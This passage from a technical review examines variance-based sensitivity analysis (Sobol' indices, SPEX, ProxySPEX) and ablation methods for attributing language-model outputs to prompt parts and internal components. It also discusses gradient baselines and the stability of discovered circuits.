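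A word that raises the output by 0.2 and one that lowers it by 0.2 get the same share of variance if they occur equally often. With masks, the same runs also give a signed effect, the average output with the word minus the average without it. When fair coin flips set the masks, this difference equals −2F({i}), which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. It is ½ for each of the two redundant sentences.

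But signed effects can cancel in an average, as in Morris screening. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, trained a small neural network to predict the medical insurance premiums of 986 people. Age lowered the predicted premium for people under 30 and raised it for people over 50. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted the signed values for each person before averaging. A researcher could do the same for each prompt.

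### Rare causes

Suppose a certain phrase appears in 0.1% of prompts and raises the output by 1, and a common word appears in half of them and raises it by 0.2. If the two occur independently, their variances are

phrase: 0.001 × 0.999 × 1² ≈ 0.0010

word: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.0100

The phrase accounts for about 9% of the variance and the word for about 91%, although the phrase has five times the word's effect when it appears. If the output measured how harmful a response is, the phrase could easily be the more important finding. A sample of 1,000 prompts also has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase, in which case its estimated share would be zero.

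Engineers have a similar problem with rare failures such as floods. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two ways of dealing with it. Target sensitivity analysis finds what causes the extreme outputs. It replaces the output with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is 0.5, only the phrase can push the output above it, so the phrase accounts for 100% of the variance. Conditional sensitivity analysis finds what makes some extreme outputs more extreme than others. It uses only the cases above the threshold. The phrase is present in all of them, so it accounts for none of the remaining variance, and the common word accounts for all of it.

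Measures that compare whole distributions instead of variances do not necessarily help. One such measure, δ, is half the average area between the output's overall distribution and its distribution once one input is known. In this example, δ is 0.5 for the common word and only 0.002 for the phrase, because the phrase is absent from nearly every prompt and knowing that it is absent barely changes the output's distribution.

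A researcher who already suspects that the phrase has an effect can include it in more of the prompts. If it appeared in half of them, it would account for 96% of the variance, though that figure would show what the phrase can do, not how much it matters in ordinary use. None of these measures can find a phrase that never appears in the sample.

Analysing subgroups separately can help with causes that are less rare. In the insurance example, age was the most important feature overall, but among people aged 30 to 40 the most important feature was whether they had had a transplant. An analysis of all requests to a language model could similarly miss what matters most in requests about medication, for example.

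### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

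The theorem concerns using an input's score to decide between two possibilities for how the model responds to small changes in that input, such as whether the output rises or falls. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, no rule based on the score is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. For example, if a model f has one input, its integrated gradients score from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 is f(1) − f(0). If one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, and another's rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls to 0.5, both get a score of 0.5. But raising the input slightly above 1 would raise the first output and lower the second.

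The guarantee fails because of the worst case, so such scores could still be informative for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. When used to predict whether to raise or lower an input, or whether the output was sensitive to it, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the simpler tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

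Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change.

Sobol' indices and Shapley effects are not complete in this sense either, because they divide a variance instead of the difference between one output and a baseline, so the theorem does not cover them. It also does not cover on/off masks, because it requires inputs that can move by small amounts. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs only if they can take more than a few values.

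But variance-based indices have a similar problem for a simpler reason: reversing the sign of a model's output leaves every index unchanged, so the indices alone cannot show whether to raise or lower an input. A positive total index also does not show that the output is sensitive to small changes near a particular input, because all the variation could occur elsewhere in the range. A total index of exactly zero is more informative, because with independent masks that can produce every combination, it means that removing the masked part never changes the output, whatever else is missing.

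For most purposes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. A Sobol' analysis already involves many such runs, and a researcher who keeps the individual outputs can use them directly. For example, the researcher can check whether the model still gets the date of the battle right without the first sentence by looking at the runs that left that sentence out.

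## Can variance-based methods show which parts of a prompt mattered?

Variance-based methods can find the words and sentences that affect a language model's answer, including some that matter only in combination. Methods that also estimate these interactions predict the effect of removing many parts of a prompt better than methods that only score each part separately. But none of the studies covered here compares Sobol' indices with recent gradient repairs such as AttnLRP or GIM on the same current language model, so we do not know which would do better.

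### Sobol' indices for images and film reviews

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, brought Sobol' indices to the explanation of neural networks. They worked mainly with image classifiers. They divided each image into 11 × 11 regions and gave every region a random number m between 0 and 1, which set how far the region faded towards a plain baseline colour:

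masked region = m × original + (1 − m) × baseline

Each region is then one input. Fel and colleagues estimated the total indices with Jansen's formula and 32 rows, which takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs per image. They drew the masks from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible combinations more evenly than independent draws.

To test the scores, they turned pixels grey in order of importance and averaged the classifier's remaining confidence over 2,000 images. Lower is better:

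| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Plain gradient | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Gradient × input | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |

RISE, an earlier method, averages random masks, weighting each by the classifier's output on the masked input. The Sobol' indices beat it on all four classifiers with half as many runs. But integrated gradients and even gradient × input beat the Sobol' indices on three of the four. On the fourth, ResNet50V2, the Sobol' indices beat integrated gradients by only 0.002.

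First-order indices did worse than total indices on every classifier, scoring 0.170 on ResNet50V2 compared with 0.121. Fel and colleagues take this as evidence that interactions between regions matter, but sampling error could also explain part of the gap. In a simple additive model with 32 random rows, if a region accounts for 1% of the variance, the estimate of its total index would typically be off by about a quarter of a percentage point. The first-order estimate would be off by more than three points, which is enough to rank regions in the wrong order.

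For text, Fel and colleagues removed a word if its random number was 0.5 or less and kept it otherwise. They explained two classifiers of film reviews, a fine-tuned BERT and an LSTM, which is an older type of network. They then deleted up to 20 words from each of 1,000 sentences in order of importance and measured how well the classifier still did. Again, lower is better:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
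|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.682 | 0.529 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.689 | 0.538 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Total Sobol' index with a sign | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |

The total index is only slightly better than the gradient methods, partly because it has no sign. The test therefore also deletes words that count against the classifier's prediction, which makes the classifier more confident. Adding a sign gives a much larger improvement, but the sign comes from removing each word on its own, and that simpler method scored best.

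Fel and colleagues think their masks removed too much, because removing half the words in a review often removes the ones that decide its sentiment. When they removed only about 5% of the words, the score on BERT fell to 0.527, about the same as for single removals. So there is no sign that measuring interactions helped on this task. They suggested it might help on harder language tasks, and later work has tested masks on some of these.

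### Finding interactions with SPEX

When a question requires facts from two articles, one fact may be of little use without the other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) is designed to find such combinations in prompts with up to about 1,000 parts. It estimates the Fourier coefficients described earlier, one for each set of parts. A prompt with 1,000 parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets, so SPEX relies on only a few of the coefficients being large.

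The method starts with 256 masks, chosen so that a short calculation on the model's outputs sorts the coefficients into 256 groups and gives the sum of each group. If only a few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient, and the sum of such a group is roughly that coefficient's value.

SPEX then works out which set of parts that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the runs but flips some parts, removing them where they were kept and keeping them where they were removed. Flipping a part reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes it. Suppose a prompt has four sentences, and a group's sum changes sign when we flip the second or third but not the first or fourth. The coefficient then belongs to the second and third sentences together.

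Flipping the words of a 900-word prompt one at a time would take 900 repeats. SPEX instead flips many words at once, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, a tool for sending messages over noisy channels. Fifty patterns can identify sets of up to about five words, even when smaller coefficients in the group obscure some of the signs. The program subtracts each coefficient it identifies, which can leave another group with only one large coefficient, and repeats this until it finds no more. It uses three independent groupings, so coefficients that share a group in one are likely to be in different groups in another. This takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs in total.

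Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. They measured this with R², the share of the output's variance that the predictions explain. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the other two tasks, HotpotQA and DROP. For Llama, the output was the probability of its original answer. HotpotQA questions require combining several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage. The last column shows results for a fit that gives each part one score and adds the scores.

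| Task | Parts in the prompt | Runs per prompt | SPEX | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

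These figures also give a variance decomposition, because when fair coin flips set the masks, the R² of the best possible additive fit equals the sum of the first-order Sobol' indices. In the short HotpotQA prompts, individual sentences therefore account for about 38% of the variance and interactions for the other 62%. However well we repair the gradient, adding up one score per sentence cannot predict more than about 38% of the variation across these masks.

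The advantage of SPEX is much smaller in long prompts, shrinking from 0.49 to 0.10 on HotpotQA. That could be because interactions matter less there or because SPEX misses more of them. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, since SPEX leaves 37% of the variance unexplained. Total Sobol' indices calculated from the recovered coefficients would also tend to be too low, because they would leave out whatever SPEX missed.

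SPEX is also not always necessary. For HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, a regression that includes every pair of sentences had an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX. Including every pair becomes impractical only in longer prompts.

In one case study, Kang and colleagues tested a SPEX explanation by editing the prompt. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is rolling away from the five people, and asked Llama-3.2-3B whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever might strain you. This is odd, because the warning is a reason not to pull it. But when Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This is only one puzzle, though, and removing sentences one at a time would have revealed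 the same thing.

### A cheaper version with decision trees

Butler and colleagues noticed that when several words have a strong joint effect, some smaller groups of those words usually do too. In 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, they took the sets of input parts with the largest coefficients and removed one part at a time from each set. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. ProxySPEX uses this pattern to find interactions with fewer model runs.

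The method runs the language model on randomly masked versions of the prompt, keeping each part with probability ½, then trains a surrogate to predict the outputs. The surrogate is a collection of decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree tests whether the prompt contains one part, then tests for another depending on the result, so each path through the tree can represent an interaction between parts.

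A program can compute the Fourier coefficients of each tree exactly. For the document that gives a battle's date in two sentences, the tree checks whether the first sentence is present and predicts 1 if it is. If not, it checks for the second sentence and predicts 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Working up from the bottom, the program replaces each check with two numbers, the average of its two branches and half the difference between them. The lower check gives an average of ½ and a coefficient of −½ for the second sentence. Combining these with the upper check's other branch, which is always 1, gives an average of ¾ and coefficients of −¼ for the first sentence, the second sentence and the pair. Averaging over all four masks gives the same values.

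ProxySPEX keeps about 200 of the largest coefficients and sometimes re-estimates them from the original runs. Butler and colleagues list influence, the numerator of the total Sobol' index, among the scores users can calculate from these coefficients.

They tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words and on HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences. The number of runs was between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n for a prompt with n parts, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences. On average, R² was about 15% to 25% higher than for an additive fit to the same runs. The additive fit stopped improving as the number of runs grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. (The paper is inconsistent about the language model. The main text names versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, and the appendix names one with 3 billion.)

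ProxySPEX also chose better groups of words or sentences to remove together. Removing its groups changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by the additive fit. Scores for single words or sentences work poorly in this kind of test when the prompt contains redundant facts.

The roughly tenfold reduction in runs compared with SPEX was measured on DistilBERT and a model that matches images with captions. Running time fell less, by about threefold and fivefold, because fitting the trees takes time too. The trees can also miss an interaction when smaller groups of the same parts have no effect of their own. For example, the answer might change when exactly one of two words is missing, but not when both are. Neither word has any effect on average, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve a tree's fit. In a simulation with interactions of this kind among five parts at a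 time, the trees did poorly.

Neither paper uses a gradient method as a baseline. Both replace missing text with an "unknown" token, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that this made nearly all the altered sentences abnormal for the instruction-tuned model they studied. A high R² therefore shows that the coefficients describe the model's behavior on heavily masked prompts, and the ranking might differ with more natural text.

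### When the answers are random

SPEX and ProxySPEX can score a fixed answer by its probability, which does not vary from run to run. Some commercial models, however, return only text, which often differs each time. Putting such answers directly into Jansen's formula can make irrelevant words look important. Suppose we score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model is right 80% of the time whichever words we remove. Two answers then differ 32% of the time, so half their average squared difference is 0.16. This equals the output's total variance, so every word gets a total index of 1 although none of them matters. A researcher would have to average many answers per mask or subtract the random part of the variance.

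Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, which Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, introduced, deals with randomness by comparing whole sets of answers. It replaces one word at a time with near-synonyms suggested by GPT-4 and samples answers to the original and altered prompts, 40 each by default. A separate model turns every answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. The word's score is the energy distance between the two sets:

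2 × average distance between the sets − average distance within each set

If the original answers are 80% "yes" and the altered ones 30%, and different answers are a distance of 1 apart, the score is 2 × 0.62 − 0.32 − 0.42 = 0.5. If both sets are 80% "yes", the score is 2 × 0.32 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, even though individual answers still differ. Shuffling the answers between the sets shows how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the observed score.

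Rauba and colleagues illustrate the method with prompts about a contract and a patient. In the contract prompt, words such as "agreement" and "California" affected the answers most, while "product" and "governed" had little effect. In the medical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. This only weakly supports their conclusion that the model's advice is stable, because swapping a symptom for a near-synonym shows little about what would happen if the symptom were missing, and 40 answers may be too few to detect a modest change.

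Despite its name, the method is closer to a gradient than to global sensitivity analysis. It makes one small change at a time and keeps every other word fixed, so it cannot measure interactions between words or divide up variance among them. It would also give low scores to a date that appears twice, because changing one copy leaves the other in place. Rauba and colleagues leave variance decomposition and changes to several words at once for future work.

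They also did not test the scores on prompts where the part that matters is known, such as a prompt with only one relevant sentence. They compared rankings across seven models and found little agreement. The highest rank correlation between any two models was 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. They interpret this as a real difference between the models, but noisy scores would produce the same pattern. Repeating the analysis on one model and checking whether the ranking stays the same would help distinguish between these explanations.

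### Does X-VARS improve on SHAP?

X-VARS adapts VARS, a variogram method, to explain machine-learning models. Razavi and colleagues claim that it takes substantially less computation than SHAP and gives more insight into nonlinearity and interactions. In their conference abstract, they give no figures for this and don't specify which version of SHAP they mean. The version matters because some are fast algorithms for decision trees, while others need many runs of the model.

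The published application of X-VARS is to water quality. *On Robustness of the Explanatory Power of Machine Learning Models* (Panigrahi, Razavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed decision trees, neural networks and kernel methods that predict conditions in an experimental pit lake. Its main finding was that changing the random seed or the data split could lead to entirely different explanations, and that models of different types relied on different information even when they predicted about equally well. This finding concerns the models more than X-VARS. The University of Saskatchewan lists the same three types of model as suitable for X-VARS and does not mention language models.

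Panigrahi also argues, in a tutorial notice, that SHAP can mislead when inputs are correlated. This concern is reasonable for lake measurements, where temperature and oxygen vary together, but it does not apply to a prompt whose words a researcher masks independently.

Masking would also remove the main attraction of VARS, because a word is either present or absent, which leaves only one distance to examine. If each word is masked with probability one half, the variogram at that distance is twice the numerator of the total Sobol' index. X-VARS might be useful for inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of an image region, but there is no reason yet to expect it to work better than Sobol' indices on masked prompts.

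### The comparison that is missing

The closest study to a direct comparison is still that of Fel and colleagues. It includes integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, but it predates AttnLRP and GIM, and its largest text model is BERT. Kang and colleagues used newer models, as did Butler and colleagues, but neither study included gradient methods.

A useful study would run both kinds of method on the same open-weight models, since gradients require access to a model's internals. It would divide each prompt into sentences, add up the gradient scores within each sentence, and use every method to explain the same difference between two logits. The methods would include gradient × input, integrated gradients, AttnLRP, GIM, single-sentence removal, Jansen's total indices and ProxySPEX.

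No single test would be fair to all the methods. Predicting outputs for prompts with half their sentences removed favours ProxySPEX, which learns from such prompts, and predicting the effect of removing one sentence favours the method that removes sentences one at a time. The study should therefore measure the effects of removing one sentence, a few sentences and half the sentences, with at least two kinds of replacement text. Some prompts should have a known structure, such as a fact stated twice or an answer that needs two facts. A correct method would have to score both copies of the repeated fact as important.

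A fair comparison should also allow follow-up tests that use the computation gradient methods save. For a prompt of 100 sentences, a researcher could use GIM to choose ten, then run the model on all 1,024 combinations of keeping or removing them. This would measure every interaction among the ten exactly, with the other 90 sentences left in place, and would take about a fifth of the runs in the largest ProxySPEX test. The shortcut would fail if the gradient gave both copies of a repeated fact a score near zero and GIM therefore left them out of the ten. Testing it would show whether corrections for self-repair work well enough to make a full variance-based analysis unnecessary.

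## Can variance-based methods show which internal components mattered?

Variance-based scores can rank some internal components much higher than other methods do. But in the most detailed example, the scores are not true Sobol' indices. The higher ranking may come mostly from squaring each change in the output before averaging, which a researcher could do without global sensitivity analysis.

### Masking concepts

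One way to get true Sobol' indices inside a model is to vary random masks instead of the activations. *CRAFT* (2022) did this for image classifiers, and Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, adapted it to language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They split the last layer's activations into a few "concepts", patterns that recur across many texts. They then multiplied the strength of each concept by a random number, rebuilt the activations and ran the final classification step. They used Jansen's formula to calculate each concept's total index.

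The random numbers are independent even if the concepts are not, as with masked words. But only the final step runs after the masking, so the indices show which concepts that step uses, not which earlier heads or layers produced them.

### Swapping and zeroing

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, come closest to applying Sobol' indices to the components of a language model. They call their method Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. It treats all the attention heads in a layer as one group and the layer's MLP as another, so the 12 layers of GPT-2 small give 24 groups. The output is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For each group, the method works as follows:

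1. Pair each prompt with a similar donor prompt, chosen from the ten with the closest logit gaps and direct contributions from each layer.
2. Run the original prompt, but replace the group's output at the last token with its output on the donor prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the group's output at the last token set to zero.
4. Calculate an index for each kind of change:

index = average of (original output − changed output)² / (2 × variance of the original output)

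5. Subtract the zero index from the swap index.

The swap index has the same form as Jansen's formula. If the difference is positive, swapping the group's output does more damage than removing it, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the group carries content specific to the prompt. If it is negative, removing the output does more damage, and they conclude that the rest of the model depends on the group being present, whatever the prompt.

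They used 500 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks: recalling facts, identifying an indirect object and continuing a repeated sequence. In factual recall, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small had the highest swap index of the 24 groups, at 0.181. It ranked only 9th by zeroing, 13th by AtP* (the corrected form of attribution patching) and 11th by direct logit attribution, which counts only what a component adds directly to the logits. In one example, GPT-2 correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When the donor prompt was "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the swap moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions.

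### What does the first MLP layer carry?

Each of these prompts has a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, and a relation, such as ownership. Guo and colleagues chose donors that shared one or neither of these, with 141 pairs of each kind:

| Donor prompt | Swap index, first MLP layer | Swap index, tenth attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
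| Same relation | 0.081 | Little change |

They conclude that the first MLP layer mainly carries information about the relation and the tenth attention layer mainly carries information about the subject. The second conclusion fits earlier research. When they scored individual heads in the last three layers, the top-scoring head was in the tenth layer, and other researchers had already linked it to retrieving facts.

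The result for the first MLP layer may have a simpler explanation. Prompts about the same relation often end in the same word, and sharing a relation may lower the index mainly for that reason. At the last token, this layer receives that token's embedding and whatever the first attention layer has added, so the swap in the Yahoo example replaces information about "by" with information about "in". Using donors with a different relation but the same last word would test this explanation.

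Pairs with the same relation also had more similar original outputs than pairs with the same subject. Guo and colleagues argue that this makes their result for the first MLP layer conservative, but this similarity could lower the same-relation index. It probably does not explain the whole drop, because the index stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 whether they used the closest donor or a random one.

To test how the swap affects the answer, they also repeated it in the first MLP layer while holding ("clamping") the outputs of late layers at their original values. Clamping removed 82% of the mean squared change in the output. Clamping only the late MLP layers accounted for 57 percentage points that clamping attention could not, and clamping only the late attention layers accounted for 17. Most of the effect therefore passes through later layers instead of going straight to the logits, which helps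 explain why direct logit attribution ranks the first MLP layer so low.

An 82% fall in squared change is only a 58% fall in the typical size of the change, since √0.18 is about 0.42. The test also does not show that the later layers process information about the relation, because clamping them would block much of the effect of any disturbance that passes through them, including random noise.

### Does the improvement come from squaring or swapping?

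Dividing by twice the output variance cannot affect the ranking, because the divisor is the same for every group. That leaves squaring and swapping.

In a later test, Guo and colleagues define the zeroing score as the average drop in the logit gap. If they used the same score for the 9th-place ranking, increases on some prompts would have cancelled decreases on others, which squaring prevents. When they replaced each group's output with its average over all prompts and squared the changes, the first MLP layer ranked first, at 0.103 compared with 0.027 for the runner-up. So the layer can rank first without any swapping.

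Cancellation between prompts does not explain the first MLP layer's low AtP* ranking. Guo and colleagues took absolute values before averaging over prompts, and the layer ranked between 9th and 14th in every version they tried. But squaring does more than prevent cancellation, because it also gives more weight to large effects. If one group changes the output by 3 on only a tenth of prompts and another changes it by 0.5 on all of them, the second has the larger average change (0.5 compared with 0.3), but the first has the larger average squared change (0.9 compared with 0.25). The first MLP layer's effects are similarly uneven. Its swap index was 0.93 for prompts about ownership but no more than 0.10 for half of the 22 relations they tested separately.

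Gradient error may also contribute. Zhang and Wang found that errors in attribution patching come mainly from nonlinearity in the rest of the network, which AtP*'s softmax correction mostly doesn't address. This could affect the first MLP layer in particular, since nearly the whole network comes after it.

Ranking the groups by signed, absolute and squared changes, for both swapping and zeroing, would distinguish between these explanations. The method already produces the outputs needed, so this would require no further runs of the model.

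### Is swapping worse than deleting?

The difference between the two indices is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose the model's output simply equals one component's output, which takes two values equally often, and donors are random:

| Component's output | Swap index | Zero index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

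All three components carry the same information about the prompt. The difference changes sign only because their average outputs differ. In the top row, swapping scores twice as high as zeroing because a swap replaces one varying value with another, which doubles the mean squared change.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the output responds almost linearly and that each group's output is a constant part plus a part that varies with the prompt. The difference is then positive if the varying part has the larger mean squared effect on the output. This is a reasonable way to separate the two roles, but the difference can be positive even if wrong information does no special damage.

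They also checked their result by replacing the group's output with its average instead of zero, and the difference was still positive. But in the table, this replacement would give an index of 0.5 in every row, so the difference would always be +0.5. We would expect a positive difference from any component that responds linearly. For the first MLP layer in GPT-2, the swap index was 0.170, less than twice the average-replacement index of 0.103.

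Some results suggest that wrong information causes extra damage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the swap index for the first MLP layer was 5.37 times the zero index, well above the factor of two that a linear response can produce. In GPT-2, replacing the layer's output with random noise gave an index of 0.101, while replacing it with activations from prompts for an unrelated task gave 0.196.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing an activation. It deletes information about the prompt, but it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage to the model's predictions. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the damage from this constant, as a share of the damage from other replacements, was as follows for the median component:

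| Other replacement | Share of its damage |
|---|---|
| Output from a random prompt | 17.7% |
| Average output | 33.0% |
| Zero | 11.1% |

Most of the damage from a random swap therefore does not come from losing information. The same is true of zeroing, so setting a component to zero is not a neutral way to remove its information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zeroing too aggressive, because removing even an irrelevant component can give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. The difference that Guo and colleagues calculate is therefore between two kinds of disruption, neither of which only removes information.

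### How close are the scores to Sobol' indices?

The formulas for Sobol' indices assume independent inputs, but the components of a language model all respond to the same prompt. Li and Janson note that one neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the others in its layer. Guo and colleagues therefore define an ideal index in which each group's output comes independently from a different prompt. No real prompt would produce such a combination, so it is unclear whether this index describes anything we want to know about the model.

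The ideal index also holds all other groups fixed when one changes, whereas in a real swap, later groups change in response. This difference could matter a lot, because holding the late layers fixed in the clamping test removed most of the effect.

Guo and colleagues prove that the swap index differs from the ideal by at most

(16Bε₁ + 3ε₂) / v

Here B is the largest size the output can have, v is a lower limit on its variance in the ideal case, ε₁ measures how far a real swap departs from the intended replacement, and ε₂ measures the effect of dependence between groups. The bound held in simulations of a small artificial network, but it can be very loose. If B is 10 and v is 4, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only if ε₁ is below 0.0025, even when the groups are independent.

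A true Sobol' index cannot exceed 1, so they treat any higher value as a warning that the change has pushed the model into an unnatural state. Across the three GPT-2 tasks, this rule excluded 3 of 72 results, all in the first layer. In one sequence prompt, swapping the first MLP layer moved the right answer from rank 1 to rank 3,408.

The warning can catch gross failures like this one, but an index that should be 0.05 could come out at 0.5 without triggering it. The warning can also be a false alarm when a component is zeroed. In the last row of the table of simple components, the zero index is 2.5 only because the component's average is far from zero.

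### Other tasks and a pruning test

The swap index sometimes agrees with methods that need less computation. On the indirect-object task, it ranked the tenth attention layer near the top, and so did AtP* and direct logit attribution. A group's role depends on the task. The first MLP layer had the largest positive difference in factual recall but a negative one on the indirect-object task.

The factual recall result only partly carried over to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first attention layer had the largest swap index, but its difference was strongly negative, so by the method's reasoning it does not mainly carry content. The first MLP layer was still in the top three and had a positive difference. Qwen, the larger of the two models, has only 1.5 billion parameters, so these experiments cannot show whether the method works better than gradients at the model sizes where people worry about gradients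 most.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether their ranking identifies the groups that GPT-2 needs for factual recall. They kept only the top-ranked groups and set the others to zero at the last token. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, followed by how much of the original gap between the two logits remained. The full model gave the right answer the higher logit 91.2% of the time.

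| Ranking | 2 groups kept | 4 groups kept | 8 groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap index | 70.0%, 78.5% | 75.4%, 50.2% | 81.6%, 76.4% |
| Zeroing | 57.4%, 26.4% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 81.4%, 63.6% |
| Random groups | 59.5%, 26.7% | 63.1%, 35.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

The swap ranking is clearly better with two groups, but its advantage in accuracy disappears with four or eight.

They also claim that keeping eight groups shows that 43.6% of the model's parameters could be removed with the same results. This does not follow, because they zeroed the other groups only at the last token. Those groups still processed all the earlier tokens, and the attention layers they kept could use that output, which a model without those parameters would not have.

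### How stable are findings about circuits?

Many researchers use component scores to choose a circuit, a small set of connections meant to account for how a model does a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tests how much circuits change with the prompts and settings. It mainly studies EAP-IG, which applies attribution patching to connections and averages gradients as integrated gradients does.

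They first measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with plain gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. Because even the exact effects varied, some of the variation comes from the model itself, and more accurate estimates would not remove it.

An average can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But when many connections score close to the cut-off, small errors determine which ones are included in the circuit.

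To see how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of each set of prompts and found a circuit for each. They compared pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
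| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one result reaches it. That result, for GPT-2's subject–verb agreement circuit, is not very informative because the circuit contained only one connection.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. The evidence is limited, because they compared GPT-2 with two versions of one model from another family. The circuits also differed in quality. On the indirect-object task, the GPT-2 circuits disagreed with the full model on 11% of prompts, while the Llama-3.2-1B circuits disagreed on 66%. Circuits that fail to reproduce the model's behaviour might well be unstable at any size.

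Settings mattered even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how they combined scores across prompts and what they patched in reduced the Jaccard index to 0.086 on the greater-than task. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three. Because the circuits differed so much in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one.

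In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced one source of instability. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by an activation's total change, as if the activation changed evenly along the path. Their method multiplies the gradient at each step by the actual change during that step. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path, where its gradient is 2, and stays constant in the second half, where its gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 1 by the total change of 1 and gives 1, while the new method gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, the actual contribution. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the new method's circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

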